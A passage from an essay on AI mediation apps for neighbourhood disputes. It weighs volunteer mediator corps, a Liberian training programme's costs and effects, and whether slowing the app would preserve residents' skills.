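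The drop in violence also lasted three years, apparently without refresher courses. But about 30% of residents in the untrained communities reported a serious dispute in the past year, so trained villagers probably had many chances to use their training. Residents of a quiet housing estate might have to act out disputes to get as much practice. Organisers there would also have to invite people individually, as in Liberia, because those who volunteer for role-play may need it least.

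Funding a corps of volunteer mediators would preserve skills in the people who seem to learn the most and give Ruth and Daniel someone to turn to in an outage. Nobody has tested such a fallback by switching an AI mediator off, but the cuts to the US federal service show that a laid-off mediator may not be available later.

Volunteers also need cases to stay in practice. If a town has ten volunteers who work in pairs, and each needs one case a month, they need 60 cases a year between them. If the town has 200 disputes a year that need a mediator, the app would have to send 30% of them to the volunteers, including some from people who would have preferred the app. One case a month is a guess, and a lower figure would make the scheme much easier to run. But with no cases, the volunteers would be in the same position as mediators in China, whose numbers rose while their work disappeared.

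### Who would pay

The Liberian programme cost $1.2 million, or roughly $100 for each person trained. Hartman and colleagues estimate that it prevented 1,269 acts of property destruction or violence, at a cost of $946 each. That is more than twice what the average Liberian earned in a year, and they doubt the programme was good value compared with other aid. They suggest trying radio, television or school lessons, which would be cheaper but would give people less practice.

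In a rich country, the residents' time would be worth more than the money spent on training them. Training 15% of an estate's 1,000 adults for eight days each would take 1,200 days in total. A council could reasonably ask whether that time would be better used for something else, especially if an outage is unlikely or would be short.

The other proposals would do the most harm to people who now get no help at all. A night-shift worker who has put up with a neighbour's noise for years could get settlement terms from an AI mediator this evening. If the mediator first sends her to knock on the neighbour's door and then asks her a dozen questions, she may give up and lose that remedy for the sake of a skill the community may never need.

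Making the app slower could even reduce the amount of practice people get. Suppose, as before, that neighbours have 100 grievances a year. A free AI mediator leads them to raise 60 and leaves them half the work, which gives 30 units of practice. A more demanding version leaves them 70% of the work but puts some people off, so they raise only 40. That gives 28 units, and 20 more grievances go unheard. If they still raised 50, they would get 35 units. A company could find out which case is closer to the truth by randomly assigning users to each version and counting how many never finish.
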